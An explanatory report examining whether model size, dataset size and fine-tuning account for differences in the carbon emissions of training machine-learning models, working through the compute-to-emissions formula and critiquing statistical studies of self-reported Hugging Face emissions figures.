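# Do model size, dataset size and fine-tuning explain differences in the carbon emissions of training machine-learning models?

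## What training emissions are and how they are calculated

Training a machine-learning model means running a very large number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, often for weeks and usually in a data centre. The chips use electricity, and on most power grids, generating it emits greenhouse gases. A model's training emissions are the emissions from that electricity. The term normally excludes emissions from making the chips and from the electricity later used to run the finished model.

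Training emissions are measured in CO2 equivalent, or CO2e, because different greenhouse gases warm the climate by different amounts. In *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) define CO2e as the quantity of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as the gases in question. Published figures for single models vary enormously. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) cite 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. They also cite a text-moderation model whose page gives 0.04 grams, which they reject as too low to be real.

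A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and model size is usually measured by how many there are. A "7B" model has about seven billion. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The amount of computation in training depends on the number of tokens processed, which is the dataset size times the number of passes over the dataset and can be far larger than the dataset itself. The European Commission's (2025) guidance on measuring training compute under the EU's AI Act gives the example of a model that made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens and so processed about 10 trillion.

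Pretraining is training from scratch on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on much less data. Many models go through both. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) pretrained Meta's Llama 2 family of models on 2 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned them into chat assistants.

### From operations to tonnes

Few developers publish how much electricity a training run used, so most estimates rely on other facts about the run. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) describes this as a sort of reverse engineering. The full calculation has four steps.

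It starts with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and for a dense transformer (one that uses all its parameters on every token) a simple rule holds:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the rule. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which makes six in all. The rule ignores the extra work of relating each token to the others in the text, which is small as long as the model is wide compared with the length of text it reads at once. The rule is also less reliable for small models, where the table that turns tokens into numbers can hold a large share of the parameters.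 *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that leaving that table out causes a systematic bias in small models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so the calculation should include only those active parameters.

The next step is to divide the number of operations by the speed a chip actually achieves, which gives the training time in chip-hours. This speed is well below the peak on the datasheet because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

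Chip-hours times the power of each chip gives the electricity that the chips use. The building needs more than that, mainly for cooling, and the calculation covers this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity of its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means a fifth extra. Finally, multiplying by the grid's carbon intensity, the CO2e it emits per kilowatt-hour, gives emissions. In one line:

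emissions ≈ (6 × parameters × tokens ÷ achieved speed) × chip power × PUE × carbon intensity

A developer who has logged the chip-hours can skip the first two steps. *LLaMA* (2023), the report on Meta's earlier models, uses only hours, power, a PUE of 1.1 and a carbon intensity of 0.385 kg per kWh. It applies the same carbon intensity to every model to compare them as if they had all run in the same data centre.

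For example, the rule estimates that training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^22, operations. NVIDIA lists its A100 chip with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and a maximum power of 400 watts. At 35% of peak speed, the efficiency that Wang and colleagues assume for this chip, training takes about 214,000 chip-hours. If each chip draws 400 watts throughout, the chips use about 85,500 kWh, and a PUE of 1.2 raises the total to 102,600 kWh. On a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh, training emits 41 tonnes.

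| | Pretraining | Same run, cleaner grid | Fine-tuning the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 100 million |
| Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Chip-hours | 214,000 | 214,000 | 11 |
| Electricity (kWh) | 102,600 | 102,600 | 5.1 |
| Emissions | 41 tonnes | 4.1 tonnes | 2 kg |

The model and its training are the same in the second column. A tenfold gap between grids is realistic, because in 2019 Lacoste and colleagues found a gap of about fortyfold between data-centre locations.

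In the third column, emissions fall by a factor of 20,000, entirely because of the lower token count. The formula has no separate term for fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small set of added parameters, which saves further operations, but the saving is limited because every token still has to pass through the rest of the model. Fine-tuning emissions are not always this low. Fine-tuning K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, used 240 A100s for five days and emitted 4.2 tonnes, compared with 165.9 tonnes for pretraining, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025).

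Llama 2 7B is a real counterpart to the model in the first column, with the same size, number of training tokens and type of chip. Touvron and colleagues report 184,320 chip-hours and 31.22 tonnes for it. Those hours imply that the chips ran at about 41% of peak, which accounts for a little over half of the gap between 31 and 41 tonnes. The rest seems to come from differences in PUE and the grid's carbon intensity. According to the paper, the calculation excludes data-centre cooling, but 184,320 hours × 0.4 kW × 1.1 × 0.385 kg/kWh gives the reported 31.22 tonnes, so Meta's researchers appear to have carried over the PUE of 1.1 and the carbon intensity of 0.385 from the earlier LLaMA report.

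Chip power is probably the least certain input, because chips seldom draw their rated maximum. K2's A100s drew about 0.34 kW each. Using that figure would lower the worked example from 41 tonnes to 35. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that servers with eight H100s, the successor to the A100, averaged no more than 76% of their rated power even during heavy training jobs. Estimates based on rated power differed from the measured figure by 27 to 37%.

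A larger error in the opposite direction comes from multiplying chip power by PUE alone. This leaves out the server's ordinary processors, memory, network equipment and fans, because PUE covers only what the building adds on top of its computers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), a study of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 language models, therefore multiplies measured chip power by 1.74 before applying PUE. If that factor also held for A100 servers, the worked example would come to about 61 tonnes at K2's measured power. Two published figures can differ by that much just because one developer counted the whole server and the other counted only the chips.

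### The runs before the final one

All of this concerns a single training run. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, proposed a broader formula for the cost of producing a result R:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

Here E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments with hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before a run. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". E and D correspond roughly to the parameters and tokens above, but Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the formula ignores repeated passes over the data.

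H accounts for the trial runs a team does to find good settings, even if it releases only one model. Twenty full-size, full-length runs take about twenty times the computation of one. Most trials are smaller or shorter than the final run, so multiplying by the number of runs overstates the total, though it can still be large. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs behind an earlier series of Allen Institute models. Those runs emitted 159 tonnes, about half as much as the final ones. For Olmo 3, development emitted more than the final runs, at 2,757 tonnes compared with 647. Developers who publish a training figure nearly always publish the one for the final run, so almost every comparison between models leaves out H.

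### Two meanings of "explain"

Whether size explains emissions depends on what "explain" means. In one sense it does, because the formula implies that doubling either the number of parameters or the number of tokens, with everything else the same, roughly doubles emissions.

In the other, statistical sense, size explains emissions if differences in size account for the differences in emissions observed among published models. No formula can establish that, because the answer depends on how the models in the sample differ. Suppose a hundred models all have 7 billion parameters but are trained on anywhere from 100 million to 2 trillion tokens. Under the assumptions of the worked example, their emissions would range from 2 kg to 41 tonnes. Size would account for none of that variation, although doubling the size of any one model would still double its emissions. Real models of equal size also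 differ in emissions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists three 7B models at 31, 52 and 70 tonnes.

Model size can also vary considerably and still explain little of the difference in emissions. The European Commission gives parameter and token counts for six unnamed language models and estimates their compute with the rule of six.

| Parameters (billions) | Tokens processed (trillions) | Compute (10^22 operations) |
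|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 17 |
| 1.7 | 36 | 37 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 18 |
| 2.6 | 10 | 15 |
| 3.8 | 3.3 | 7.5 |

The largest model needed the least compute, because it processed by far the fewest tokens.

Correlation, written r, measures how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line. It ranges from −1, a perfect falling line, through 0, no linear trend, to 1, a perfect rising line. Its square, r squared, is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Because emissions span many orders of magnitude, researchers usually take logarithms first, so that an increase from 1 kg to 10 kg counts the same as one from 100 tonnes to 1,000 tonnes. Logarithms also turn the emissions formula from a product into a sum, with one term for each factor.

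Across the six models in the table, the correlation between the logarithms of parameters and compute is about −0.2. Size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in log compute (r² ≈ 0.05), even though compute is proportional to size by construction. The number of tokens, also on a log scale, accounts for about half (r² ≈ 0.5). Six models are far too few to generalise from, and their sizes vary little because the Commission chose models with roughly a billion parameters. Size could easily account for a much larger share in a sample ranging from 10 million to 400 billion parameters.

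Regression extends the straight line to several factors, estimating how emissions vary with one factor among models that are alike in the others. When emissions and the factor are both expressed as logarithms, the slope is an elasticity, the percentage change in emissions that goes with a 1% change in the factor. The formula implies an elasticity of 1 for parameters, tokens and carbon intensity. Estimates from actual models can differ from this. Wang and colleagues found 0.83 for compute, so doubling compute goes with about 1.8 times the emissions. Elasticity is closer to the mechanical sense of "explain", and r squared is closer to the statistical one. A factor can have a steep slope but a low r squared if other differences between the models scatter them widely around the line.

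Even a slope can be misleading if there is a confound, a third factor that varies along with the one under study. Among the models that Morrison and colleagues covered in 2025, those with fewer than a billion parameters were trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, the 1B model on 3 trillion and the 13B model on 5.6 trillion. The 13B model was also trained in Iowa and the others in Texas, on a different grid. Anyone who plots emissions against size alone for these models will attribute some of the effect of the data to size. Among the Commission's six models, by contrast, the smaller ones tended to process more tokens, which hides an effect that size certainly has.

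A regression can correct for a confounding factor only if someone has recorded that factor and the regression includes it. This is a particular problem for fine-tuning, because fine-tuned models nearly always train on less data than pretrained ones. Without token counts, a comparison of the two groups cannot separate the effect of starting from an existing model from the effect of using a smaller dataset.

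## What self-reported figures on Hugging Face show

Hugging Face runs the most widely used public repository of trained models. Anyone can upload a model with a descriptive page called a model card, which has an optional field for training emissions in grams. AutoTrain, the company's automatic training service, tracks emissions for its users, according to Hugging Face's *Displaying carbon emissions for your model*.

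Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large study of these figures, *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*. They collected the records of 170,464 models uploaded up to March 2023 and found emissions figures for 1,417 (under 1%). AutoTrain had produced over 90% of these. Most of the 1,417 figures are very small, with a median of 4.69 grams.

Hardly any model cards give the size of the training data or the type of training. To study these, Castaño and colleagues took about 150 models trained without AutoTrain and filled in missing details by hand. They then dropped models with no documentation or with suspicious figures, and removed some of the repeated fine-tunings of the same base model, which left about 50 models. The findings on model size, dataset size and fine-tuning come from these models. The researchers acknowledge that others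 might not be able to reproduce the hand collection exactly.

### Model size and dataset size

In the curated set, the logarithm of emissions has a statistically significant correlation of about 0.56 with the logarithm of model size, and the same is true for dataset size. Each factor alone therefore accounts for about 31% of the variation in log emissions (0.56² ≈ 0.31).

Model size and dataset size probably overlap in the variation in emissions they account for, because larger models tend to be trained on larger datasets. Together they would account for 63% of the variation if they were uncorrelated, but 42% if the correlation between them were 0.5. Castaño and colleagues do not report that correlation or a regression that includes both factors. They write that they controlled for model and dataset size, but the results they give are two separate correlations.

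A sample of this size also leaves the correlation uncertain. If it was calculated from the same 48 models as one of the study's other tests, the 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.33 to 0.73. The share of variation associated with size could then be between 11% and 53%. For the same reason, the study's failure to find a link between emissions and performance scores such as accuracy is weak evidence that there is none. Those correlations fell between −0.3 and 0.3, and with 48 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 in either direction to be statistically significant.

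The study measures model size as the size of the stored model file. This usually follows the number of parameters, but a file that stores each parameter in 16 bits is half as large as one that stores the same parameters in 32. Dataset size is a more serious problem, because the size of the stored dataset doesn't reflect how many passes the training made over it. Bytes are also hard to compare across types of data, since a photograph can take up as much space as a long book but require a very different amount of computation.

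Some of the emissions figures are also wrong. Castaño and colleagues list BLOOM, a very large open language model, at 4.01 kg, but Wang and colleagues cite a disclosed figure of 24.7 tonnes, about 6,000 times as much. If BLOOM was in the curated set, as seems likely, this error made the link between size and emissions look weaker than it is.

Random errors in model size, dataset size and emissions tend to weaken the correlations between them. But model size and dataset size are themselves correlated, so some of the effect of dataset size inflates the correlation between model size and emissions. It is hard to tell which distortion is larger, so 31% could be too low or too high an estimate of what model size alone explains.

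Castaño and colleagues conclude that larger models and larger datasets "imply" higher emissions. All else being equal, this follows from the arithmetic of training. Their study adds evidence that the relationship also holds among real models that differ in many other ways. It reports no elasticity, and 0.56 can't be used to calculate how much more a model of twice the size emits.

### Fine-tuning and pretraining

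Castaño and colleagues also divided models into three groups: pretraining only, fine-tuning only, and both. Fine-tuning appeared to emit less than pretraining, but the difference was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.29).

They used a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the models by emissions and checks whether one group tends to rank higher than the other. The test uses only the order of the models, so a few very large values cannot dominate the result. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference in ranks at least as large as the one observed if the two groups really had the same distribution of emissions.

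"Adjusted" refers to the Holm-Bonferroni correction. A study that runs many tests is likely to get a significant result by chance, so the correction raises the p-values. It multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If Castaño and colleagues corrected all their tests together, the fine-tuning p-value was multiplied by at least two, because another test has a higher adjusted p-value, 0.57. In that case, the original fine-tuning p-value was no more than about 0.15, and possibly much lower.

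Even an uncorrected p-value of 0.29 would not show that fine-tuning and pretraining emit the same amount. A small sample can easily miss a large difference, especially when emissions vary as much as they do here. For example, if pretraining typically emitted ten times as much as fine-tuning, and emissions within each group had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, a Mann-Whitney test with 16 models per group (a third of 48) would detect the difference only about one time in four.

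The way the researchers built the curated set probably made the difference harder to find. They left out the AutoTrain models, which are probably almost all fine-tuned and whose training typically emitted a few grams. They also thinned out repeated fine-tunings of the same base. Both decisions are reasonable ways to remove poor data, but they also removed many of the fine-tuning runs with the lowest emissions.

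The researchers then cite the non-significant result to support their advice to share reusable models. This is puzzling, because adapting an existing model saves emissions only if fine-tuning it emits less carbon than training a new one.

The reported sizes of the differences are not usable either. Castaño and colleagues write that fine-tuning "consumes on average 200% less than pretraining", which is impossible, since a 100% reduction would already bring emissions to zero. They may have meant that pretraining emits 200% more, which would make fine-tuning's emissions a third of pretraining's, or that pretraining emits twice as much, which would make them half.

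They also give a median of 432.67 grams for pretraining alone and 228.92 kilograms for pretraining plus fine-tuning, and attribute the difference to the extra stage. As printed, the combined figure is about 530 times as large, which an added fine-tuning stage could hardly explain. For K2, the 65-billion-parameter model described earlier, fine-tuning added less than 3% to the emissions of pretraining. If both medians are in the same unit, pretraining alone has the higher one, and the claim that the combination emits more is wrong. If the printed units are right, the two groups must contain very different models, and comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of training type.

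*Estimating Carbon Emissions of HuggingFace AI Models* (Nulle, Kroon and Reijalt, 2024), a student reanalysis of the same data, found that only a few models had any entry for training type. It drew no conclusion about training type.

### Language and vision models

The difference between language and vision models is much clearer, with vision models emitting less (p ≈ 10^-15). Castaño and colleagues still conclude that there is not enough evidence that the application domain affects emissions, because model size confounds the comparison. The language models were larger, and larger models emit more, so size could explain the whole difference.

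This is a good reason for doubt, but the study does not test it. The obvious test is to compare language and vision models of similar size and see whether the difference disappears.

The argument also combines results from different samples. A p-value of 10^-15 cannot come from 48 models, because the exact test could not give a value below about 6 × 10^-14 even if every vision model among them ranked below every language model. The comparison must therefore use the full set of 1,417 models, most of them from AutoTrain, while the correlation of 0.56 between size and emissions comes from the curated set, which excludes AutoTrain. If size and emissions are unrelated among AutoTrain models, size cannot explain the difference between vision and language models there.

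The reanalysis by Nulle and colleagues is not very reliable evidence on this point. They fitted a linear regression to the AutoTrain models and found that emissions fell slightly as model size rose, by about 14 grams per additional gigabyte. But they used emissions in grams rather than logarithms, which lets a few large values dominate. Their predictions were typically off by about 100 grams, while most of the models emit only a few grams. They also included performance scores as predictors, and the two largest weights, for two closely related measures of summary quality, are huge and nearly cancel out, which Nulle and colleagues themselves suspect is due to overfitting.

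They also conclude that dataset size "barely influences" emissions, apparently because its weight in the regression is only 0.00000026. But that weight is in grams per byte, which equals 260 grams per gigabyte, a large amount compared with median emissions of 4.69 grams. The estimate is still unreliable, because only 65 of the 1,417 models have a recorded dataset size, and the regression leaves out any of those that did not come from AutoTrain.

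This is the closest to a replication of the 2023 study, but it reuses the same data, so it can check the analysis but not whether the findings hold for other models. No later study appears to have repeated the tests of model size, dataset size and training type on a new hand-curated sample.

### A regression on 782 models

Agarwal and Chakraborti (2025), in *The Hidden AI Race*, used a larger and more recent sample from the same site. They collected model cards for repositories dated January 2019 to June 2024, and took emissions figures from both the metadata field and the text of the card. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to extract the figures from the text. When the field and the text had the same number but different units, they used the units in the text. This should have removed some of the errors in which a developer enters kilograms as grams.

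The final sample has 782 models. The regression predicts the logarithm of emissions from the numbers of parameters, "likes" from other users and commits (saved changes to the model's repository), along with the repository's age, the application domain and the type of organisation. The number of parameters is a better measure of model size than file size in bytes. The coefficient for parameters is 0.874, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.10. The regression has a pseudo R squared of 0.77, a likelihood-based measure of fit that may differ from the share of variation given by an ordinary R squared.

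The coefficient of 0.874 is an elasticity only if the logarithms of emissions and parameters have the same base. Agarwal and Chakraborti write that they used base 10 for parameters, likes and commits, but they don't give the base for emissions. If they also used base 10 for emissions, doubling the parameters is associated with about 1.8 times the emissions. If they used the natural logarithm, the elasticity is 0.874 divided by 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10), or about 0.38, and doubling the parameters is associated with only 1.3 times the emissions.

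| Predictor | Coefficient | Effect of a tenfold increase, if emissions are in base 10 | Effect of a tenfold increase, if emissions are in natural logs | Share of remaining variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.874 | 7.5 times | 2.4 times | 7% |
| Commits | 2.231 | 170 times | 9.3 times | 45% |
| Likes | 0.131 | 1.4 times | 1.1 times | 0.7% |

The logarithm is probably natural, judging by the other coefficients. If it were base 10, a model from a university would emit about 42,000 times as much as an otherwise similar model with no listed affiliation. With natural logarithms the ratio is about 100, which is still surprising but easier to believe.

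Putting a typical small model into the equation gives the same impression. For a language model with 110 million parameters, three commits, no likes, no listed affiliation and a brand-new repository, the equation predicts 3.7 grams with natural logarithms and 20 grams with base 10. The median in the 2023 study was 4.69 grams. Neither check is conclusive, but 0.38 looks more likely than 0.874.

An elasticity of 0.38 would be far below the 1 that the emissions formula implies for parameters when everything else is equal. This would not contradict the formula, because the larger models in the sample may have trained on less data or run on more efficient chips, and the regression controls for neither.

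### What the number of commits might measure

Each predictor explains a share of the variation in emissions that all the others leave unexplained. The last column of the table, calculated from the regression's z-statistics, gives that share. It is 45% for the number of commits (saved changes to the repository) and only 7% for the number of parameters, which measures the model's size.

Agarwal and Chakraborti suggest that commits reflect repeated retraining, and that each round adds to emissions. That may be true for some models, but commits can also accumulate during a single training run. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* describes a setting that uploads the model each time the training program saves it, for instance after every pass over the data. A model trained for 50 passes would then have about 50 commits from one run.

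Commits can also reflect maintenance after training. In *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) studied more than 380,000 models and sorted models into high and low maintenance, partly by the number and frequency of their commits.

Still, the number of commits may partly reflect how long a model was trained, which is closely related to the number of tokens processed. If so, its strength as a predictor is indirect evidence that the amount of training matters a great deal. But the number of commits is a crude measure, because many commits only correct a typo in the model card, and a developer can train for weeks and upload the result once. The regression has no direct measure of dataset size or training length to compare with the number of commits.

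Training type, hardware and region are also missing, although Hugging Face's template for emissions data has fields for all three. Any of them could change the coefficient for parameters. For example, if organisations with large models tend to use newer, more efficient chips, the regression will underestimate how much model size increases emissions.

The removal of outliers is another reason to be careful with the pseudo R squared of 0.77. Agarwal and Chakraborti calculated Cook's distance for every model, which measures how much the results would change if that model were left out. They removed the models above a threshold, fitted the regression again, and repeated this until no model was above the threshold after the 17th round. The threshold in the first round was 4 divided by the number of models, or 0.0047, so they must have started with about 850 models and removed about 70.

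Checking for influential points is good practice because a single wrong unit can badly distort a regression. But removing them repeatedly discards models that lie far from the fitted line, so the line will seem to fit better than it does. It can also discard correct data, since a large pretrained model with high emissions is likely to have a high Cook's distance in a collection of mostly small models. Reporting the coefficients before and after the removals would have shown how much they depend on about 70 models.

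The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. The regression treats every model as an independent observation, which Agarwal and Chakraborti justify by the variety of contributors, tasks and dates. But some users upload many nearly identical models, which is why Castaño and colleagues had to thin them out. Twenty fine-tuned copies of one base model, trained by one user on the same machine, provide much less information than 20 unrelated models.

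### Does fine-tuning explain the lower figures for language models?

In this regression, language models emit less than other models of the same size. The coefficient of −0.379 means about 32% less if emissions are in natural logarithms, or about 58% less if they are in base-10 logarithms. Agarwal and Chakraborti suggest this is because developers of language models usually fine-tune an existing model rather than train one from scratch.

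The regression does not include training type, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning explains the difference in emissions between language models and other models. Fine-tuning is also common for vision and audio models, so it could explain the difference only if the language models in the sample were fine-tuned more often than the models they are compared with. The comparison models are mainly vision models, since the original sample had 741 language models, 95 vision models and very few others. A direct test would compare only fine-tuned language models with fine-tuned vision models. If the difference remained, fine-tuning could not be the reason for it.

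Other explanations are at least as plausible. For example, Wang and colleagues estimate that vision and multimodal models emit somewhat more per operation than language models, partly because loading and preparing images leaves chips idle.

It is also uncertain whether the difference exists. The p-value for language models is 0.035, but Agarwal and Chakraborti did not correct for the number of predictors they tested. With the Holm-Bonferroni correction that Castaño and colleagues used, the p-value would rise to at least 0.07 and no longer be significant. Removing outliers also makes the original p-value look stronger than it should.

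With parameters and commits held constant, language models emit slightly less than vision models here, whereas in the 2023 study they emitted more before any adjustment for size. This is roughly what we would expect if size caused the original difference, as Castaño and colleagues argued. The two samples differ in too many ways to settle the question, but this result supports their explanation better than anything in their own study.

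### From repository mining to cohort studies

Both studies are examples of repository mining, in which researchers look for patterns in the data a platform already holds. In *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository*, Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch (2024) propose moving to cohort studies, a method from medicine. Medical researchers follow groups of people who differ in some respect, such as whether they smoke, and compare their health over time. On Hugging Face, researchers could compare the carbon emissions of groups of models that differ in size, architecture or type of training.

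The proposal begins with stratified sampling, in which researchers would divide models by domain, file-size quartile and popularity quartile, then draw a random sample from every combination. They would follow the models through their commit histories and use matching to make the groups comparable. To study fine-tuning, for instance, they could match each fine-tuned model with a pretrained one of the same architecture and similar size. Castaño and colleagues present this as a first step towards establishing causes rather than correlations.

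Matching would address the main weakness of the comparisons so far, but only for recorded factors. The proposal mentions confounding from competitions and other community events, changes to the Hugging Face platform, and new technologies and architectures. It does not mention differences in hardware or electricity grids, which affect emissions directly and are missing from most model cards. Following models over time may also add less than it does in medicine, because most training emissions usually occur before a developer uploads the model.

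The shortage of data would be harder to overcome. Five domains, four size quartiles and four popularity quartiles make 80 combinations. If the 1,417 models with emissions figures in the 2023 study were spread evenly, each combination would have about 18, nearly all from AutoTrain. The curated set of about 50 models is too small to cover every combination. A cohort study of training emissions would probably have to recruit developers before they start training and have them record energy use, tokens, hardware and location during training.

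## Who reports emissions and what the figures leave out

By August 2025, only 2,422 of the 2,099,013 repositories on Hugging Face had the emissions field, according to Wang and colleagues. That is 0.12%, down from 0.83% in March 2023. Castaño and colleagues could not tell in 2023 whether the share of new models with emissions figures was falling (adjusted p = 0.57), but the later count leaves little doubt that it has fallen. About one in 1,900 of the roughly 1.9 million repositories the site gained between the two counts has the field. By spring 2026 the site had 2.7 million models, and Irani, in *AI model cards in carbon.txt and an AI Sustainability Directory*, found only about 2,500 with the field.

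Reporting is better for popular models. Wang and colleagues looked for training details in the model cards, configuration files and technical reports of 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each.

| Detail disclosed | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of GPU | 955 | 18% |
| Number of chips | 414 | 7.9% |
| Training emissions (after quality checks) | 292 | 5.6% |
| Training time | 179 | 3.4% |
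| Region | 54 | 1.0% |
| Electricity used | 15 | 0.3% |
| Carbon intensity of the grid | 5 | 0.1% |

Developers disclose emissions for more models than they disclose the electricity use or carbon intensity behind those emissions. Outsiders therefore cannot recalculate most of these emissions figures or adjust them to a common grid's carbon intensity.

### How selection changes a correlation

Most of the figures come from two very different groups. One is AutoTrain users, who accounted for 1,293 of the 1,417 models with reported emissions in 2023. Castaño and colleagues point out that many of these users may not have meant to report anything. The other is a few developers of large or well-known models, such as Meta, the Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI and Stability AI. Developers of closed models mostly publish nothing about their energy use, so many of the largest training runs are missing.

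A sample made up mostly of small, automatic fine-tuning runs understates how much size matters, because the models in it vary too little in size. Suppose size explains 81% of the variation in log emissions (r = 0.9) among models of all sizes. In a subset whose log sizes are spread only a quarter as widely, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line, size would explain about 21%.

Selecting models by their emissions distorts the results more, because it also changes the slope of the fitted line. If a training service accepts only short jobs that use little compute, a large model gets into the sample only when its emissions are unusually low for its size, which makes the line too flat.

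Combining the two groups can instead create a correlation that neither group has. In a hypothetical sample, 90% of the models are small and fine-tuned, and 10% are large and pretrained. The large models are typically 100 times the size of the small ones and emit 100 times as much, but size and emissions are unrelated within each group. If both quantities have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude within each group, the correlation across the whole sample is about 0.59. Size would seem to explain a third of the variation in emissions, but so would anything else that separates the groups, including training type, dataset size or the kind of organisation.

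In 2023, Castaño and colleagues used a regression on models with reported emissions to check whether model size could explain the emissions gap between language and vision models. Once the regression included size, being a language model had no significant effect on emissions (p = 0.23). But nearly all of those models came from AutoTrain, so the result is weak evidence about models that developers trained in other ways.

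### Wrong entries

Wang and colleagues found disclosed figures for 338 popular models and rejected 46 of the figures, about one in seven. They judged 33 unreliable because of clear inconsistencies, such as unit errors and typos, and 13 implausibly high or low.

The most extreme case is Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model for reasoning about video that NVIDIA made by post-training an existing 7-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA (2025) lists 16,658,432 kWh of energy use and 5,380.674 tonnes of emissions for it. Those emissions are nearly ten times the estimate Wang and colleagues cite for GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model whose training took about 100 times as many operations. Wang and colleagues also note that NVIDIA's figure is no longer on the Hugging Face page for Cosmos-Reason1-7B.

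NVIDIA's energy and emissions figures are consistent, since they imply a normal carbon intensity of 0.32 kg per kWh. The problem must be in the energy figure or in the listed computation of 3.26 × 10^21 operations. With the A100 assumptions used earlier for a 7B model, that much computation would take about 4,000 kWh, but NVIDIA lists about 4,000 times as much. Someone may have recorded watt-hours as kilowatt-hours, in which case the correct figures would be 16,658 kWh and 5.4 tonnes, which are still high but believable. The energy figure may instead cover far more work than the compute figure.

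A single entry like this can reverse the result of a comparison between training types. Wang and colleagues estimate about 4,000 tonnes in total for all the fine-tuned models in their dataset, so adding one more at 5,380 tonnes would have more than doubled the total.

Errors that understate emissions are harder to notice. The text-moderation model listed at 0.04 grams is about the size of DeBERTa, a widely used language model. Wang and colleagues calculate that 0.04 grams corresponds to about 0.0001 kWh, or roughly one second on an A100 GPU. If the uploader entered kilograms in a field meant for grams, the model actually emitted 40 grams and trained for about 15 minutes, which is reasonable for a small fine-tuning run.

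The same mistake may explain why two other models got a top rating. Castaño and colleagues proposed an A-to-E label for carbon efficiency and gave an A to biomedical-ner-all, at 0.028 grams, and BERT-Banking77, at 0.033 grams. Both figures are even lower than the one Wang and colleagues rejected. If small models are more likely to have such errors, emissions will appear to rise more steeply with size than they do.

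In the 2023 paper's discussion of its efficiency labels, the 4.01 kg figure is for dalle-mega, an image generator, not BLOOM. The next entry describes BLOOM as having the highest carbon footprint but gives no number. The 4.01 kg figure is therefore not evidence that an error in BLOOM's entry weakened the study's correlation between size and emissions.

The figure of 4.01 kg doesn't seem to be right for dalle-mega either. The field on that model's page read 450,300 grams, about 112 times as much, when Ezi reformatted it in *Model Card & Inference deactivation*. Confusing grams with kilograms would give a factor of 1,000, so the source of the 4.01 kg remains unclear.

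BLOOM's own page has a sound figure of 24.7 tonnes (24,700,000 grams), which julien-c, a member of Hugging Face's staff, submitted in *Add carbon emissions metadata*, citing the developers' paper. It is uncertain whether the 2023 analysis included this value. Castaño and colleagues report a mean of 9.35 grams. If this is the mean of all 1,417 models, their emissions total only about 13 kg, so BLOOM's figure cannot have been included. But the 9.35 grams may instead be an average of monthly medians, which the paper discusses in the same passage.

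Formatting can also decide which models a study includes. Irani found that around 650 of the roughly 2,500 models with the emissions field don't follow Hugging Face's specification. One of them is DistilGPT2, for which Hugging Face displays 149 kg while Irani's directory lists the data as missing or incorrectly formatted. BLOOM's number had underscores between its digits, which some software reads as text. Croc-Prog-HF later proposed a change, in *Fixed CO2 metadata in README.md*, so that the site would display the number properly. Two studies that collect the same field with different scripts can therefore get different samples, and losing a few very large models matters much more than losing a few small ones.

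### How accurate the tracking tools are

Even an entry with the right unit is usually an estimate. Some developers use a calculator that multiplies running time by a fixed power draw. Others run CodeCarbon, a program that reads the processors' power sensors during training.

*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) is the best recent test of both methods. Fischer plugged a workstation with one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card into an energy meter at the wall and pointed a camera at the meter's display. The workstation then ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, ranging from about 2 million to 24 billion parameters. Both methods were often wrong by up to 40%.

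The direction of the errors matters more for the comparison with model size, because the fixed-power method made small and large models look more alike in energy use than they were. It assumed that every model drew 300 watts. This overestimated the energy used by small models, which drew less, and underestimated the energy used by large ones, which drew up to 534 watts. Part of the error came from the calculator's outdated 300-watt figure, since NVIDIA rates this card at 450 watts.

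CodeCarbon's power estimates rose with model size, as actual power use did, but they were always too low, often by more than 100 watts. This is mainly because CodeCarbon cannot measure the power used by parts without sensors, such as the power supply and cooling fans. The absolute error also tended to grow with model size.

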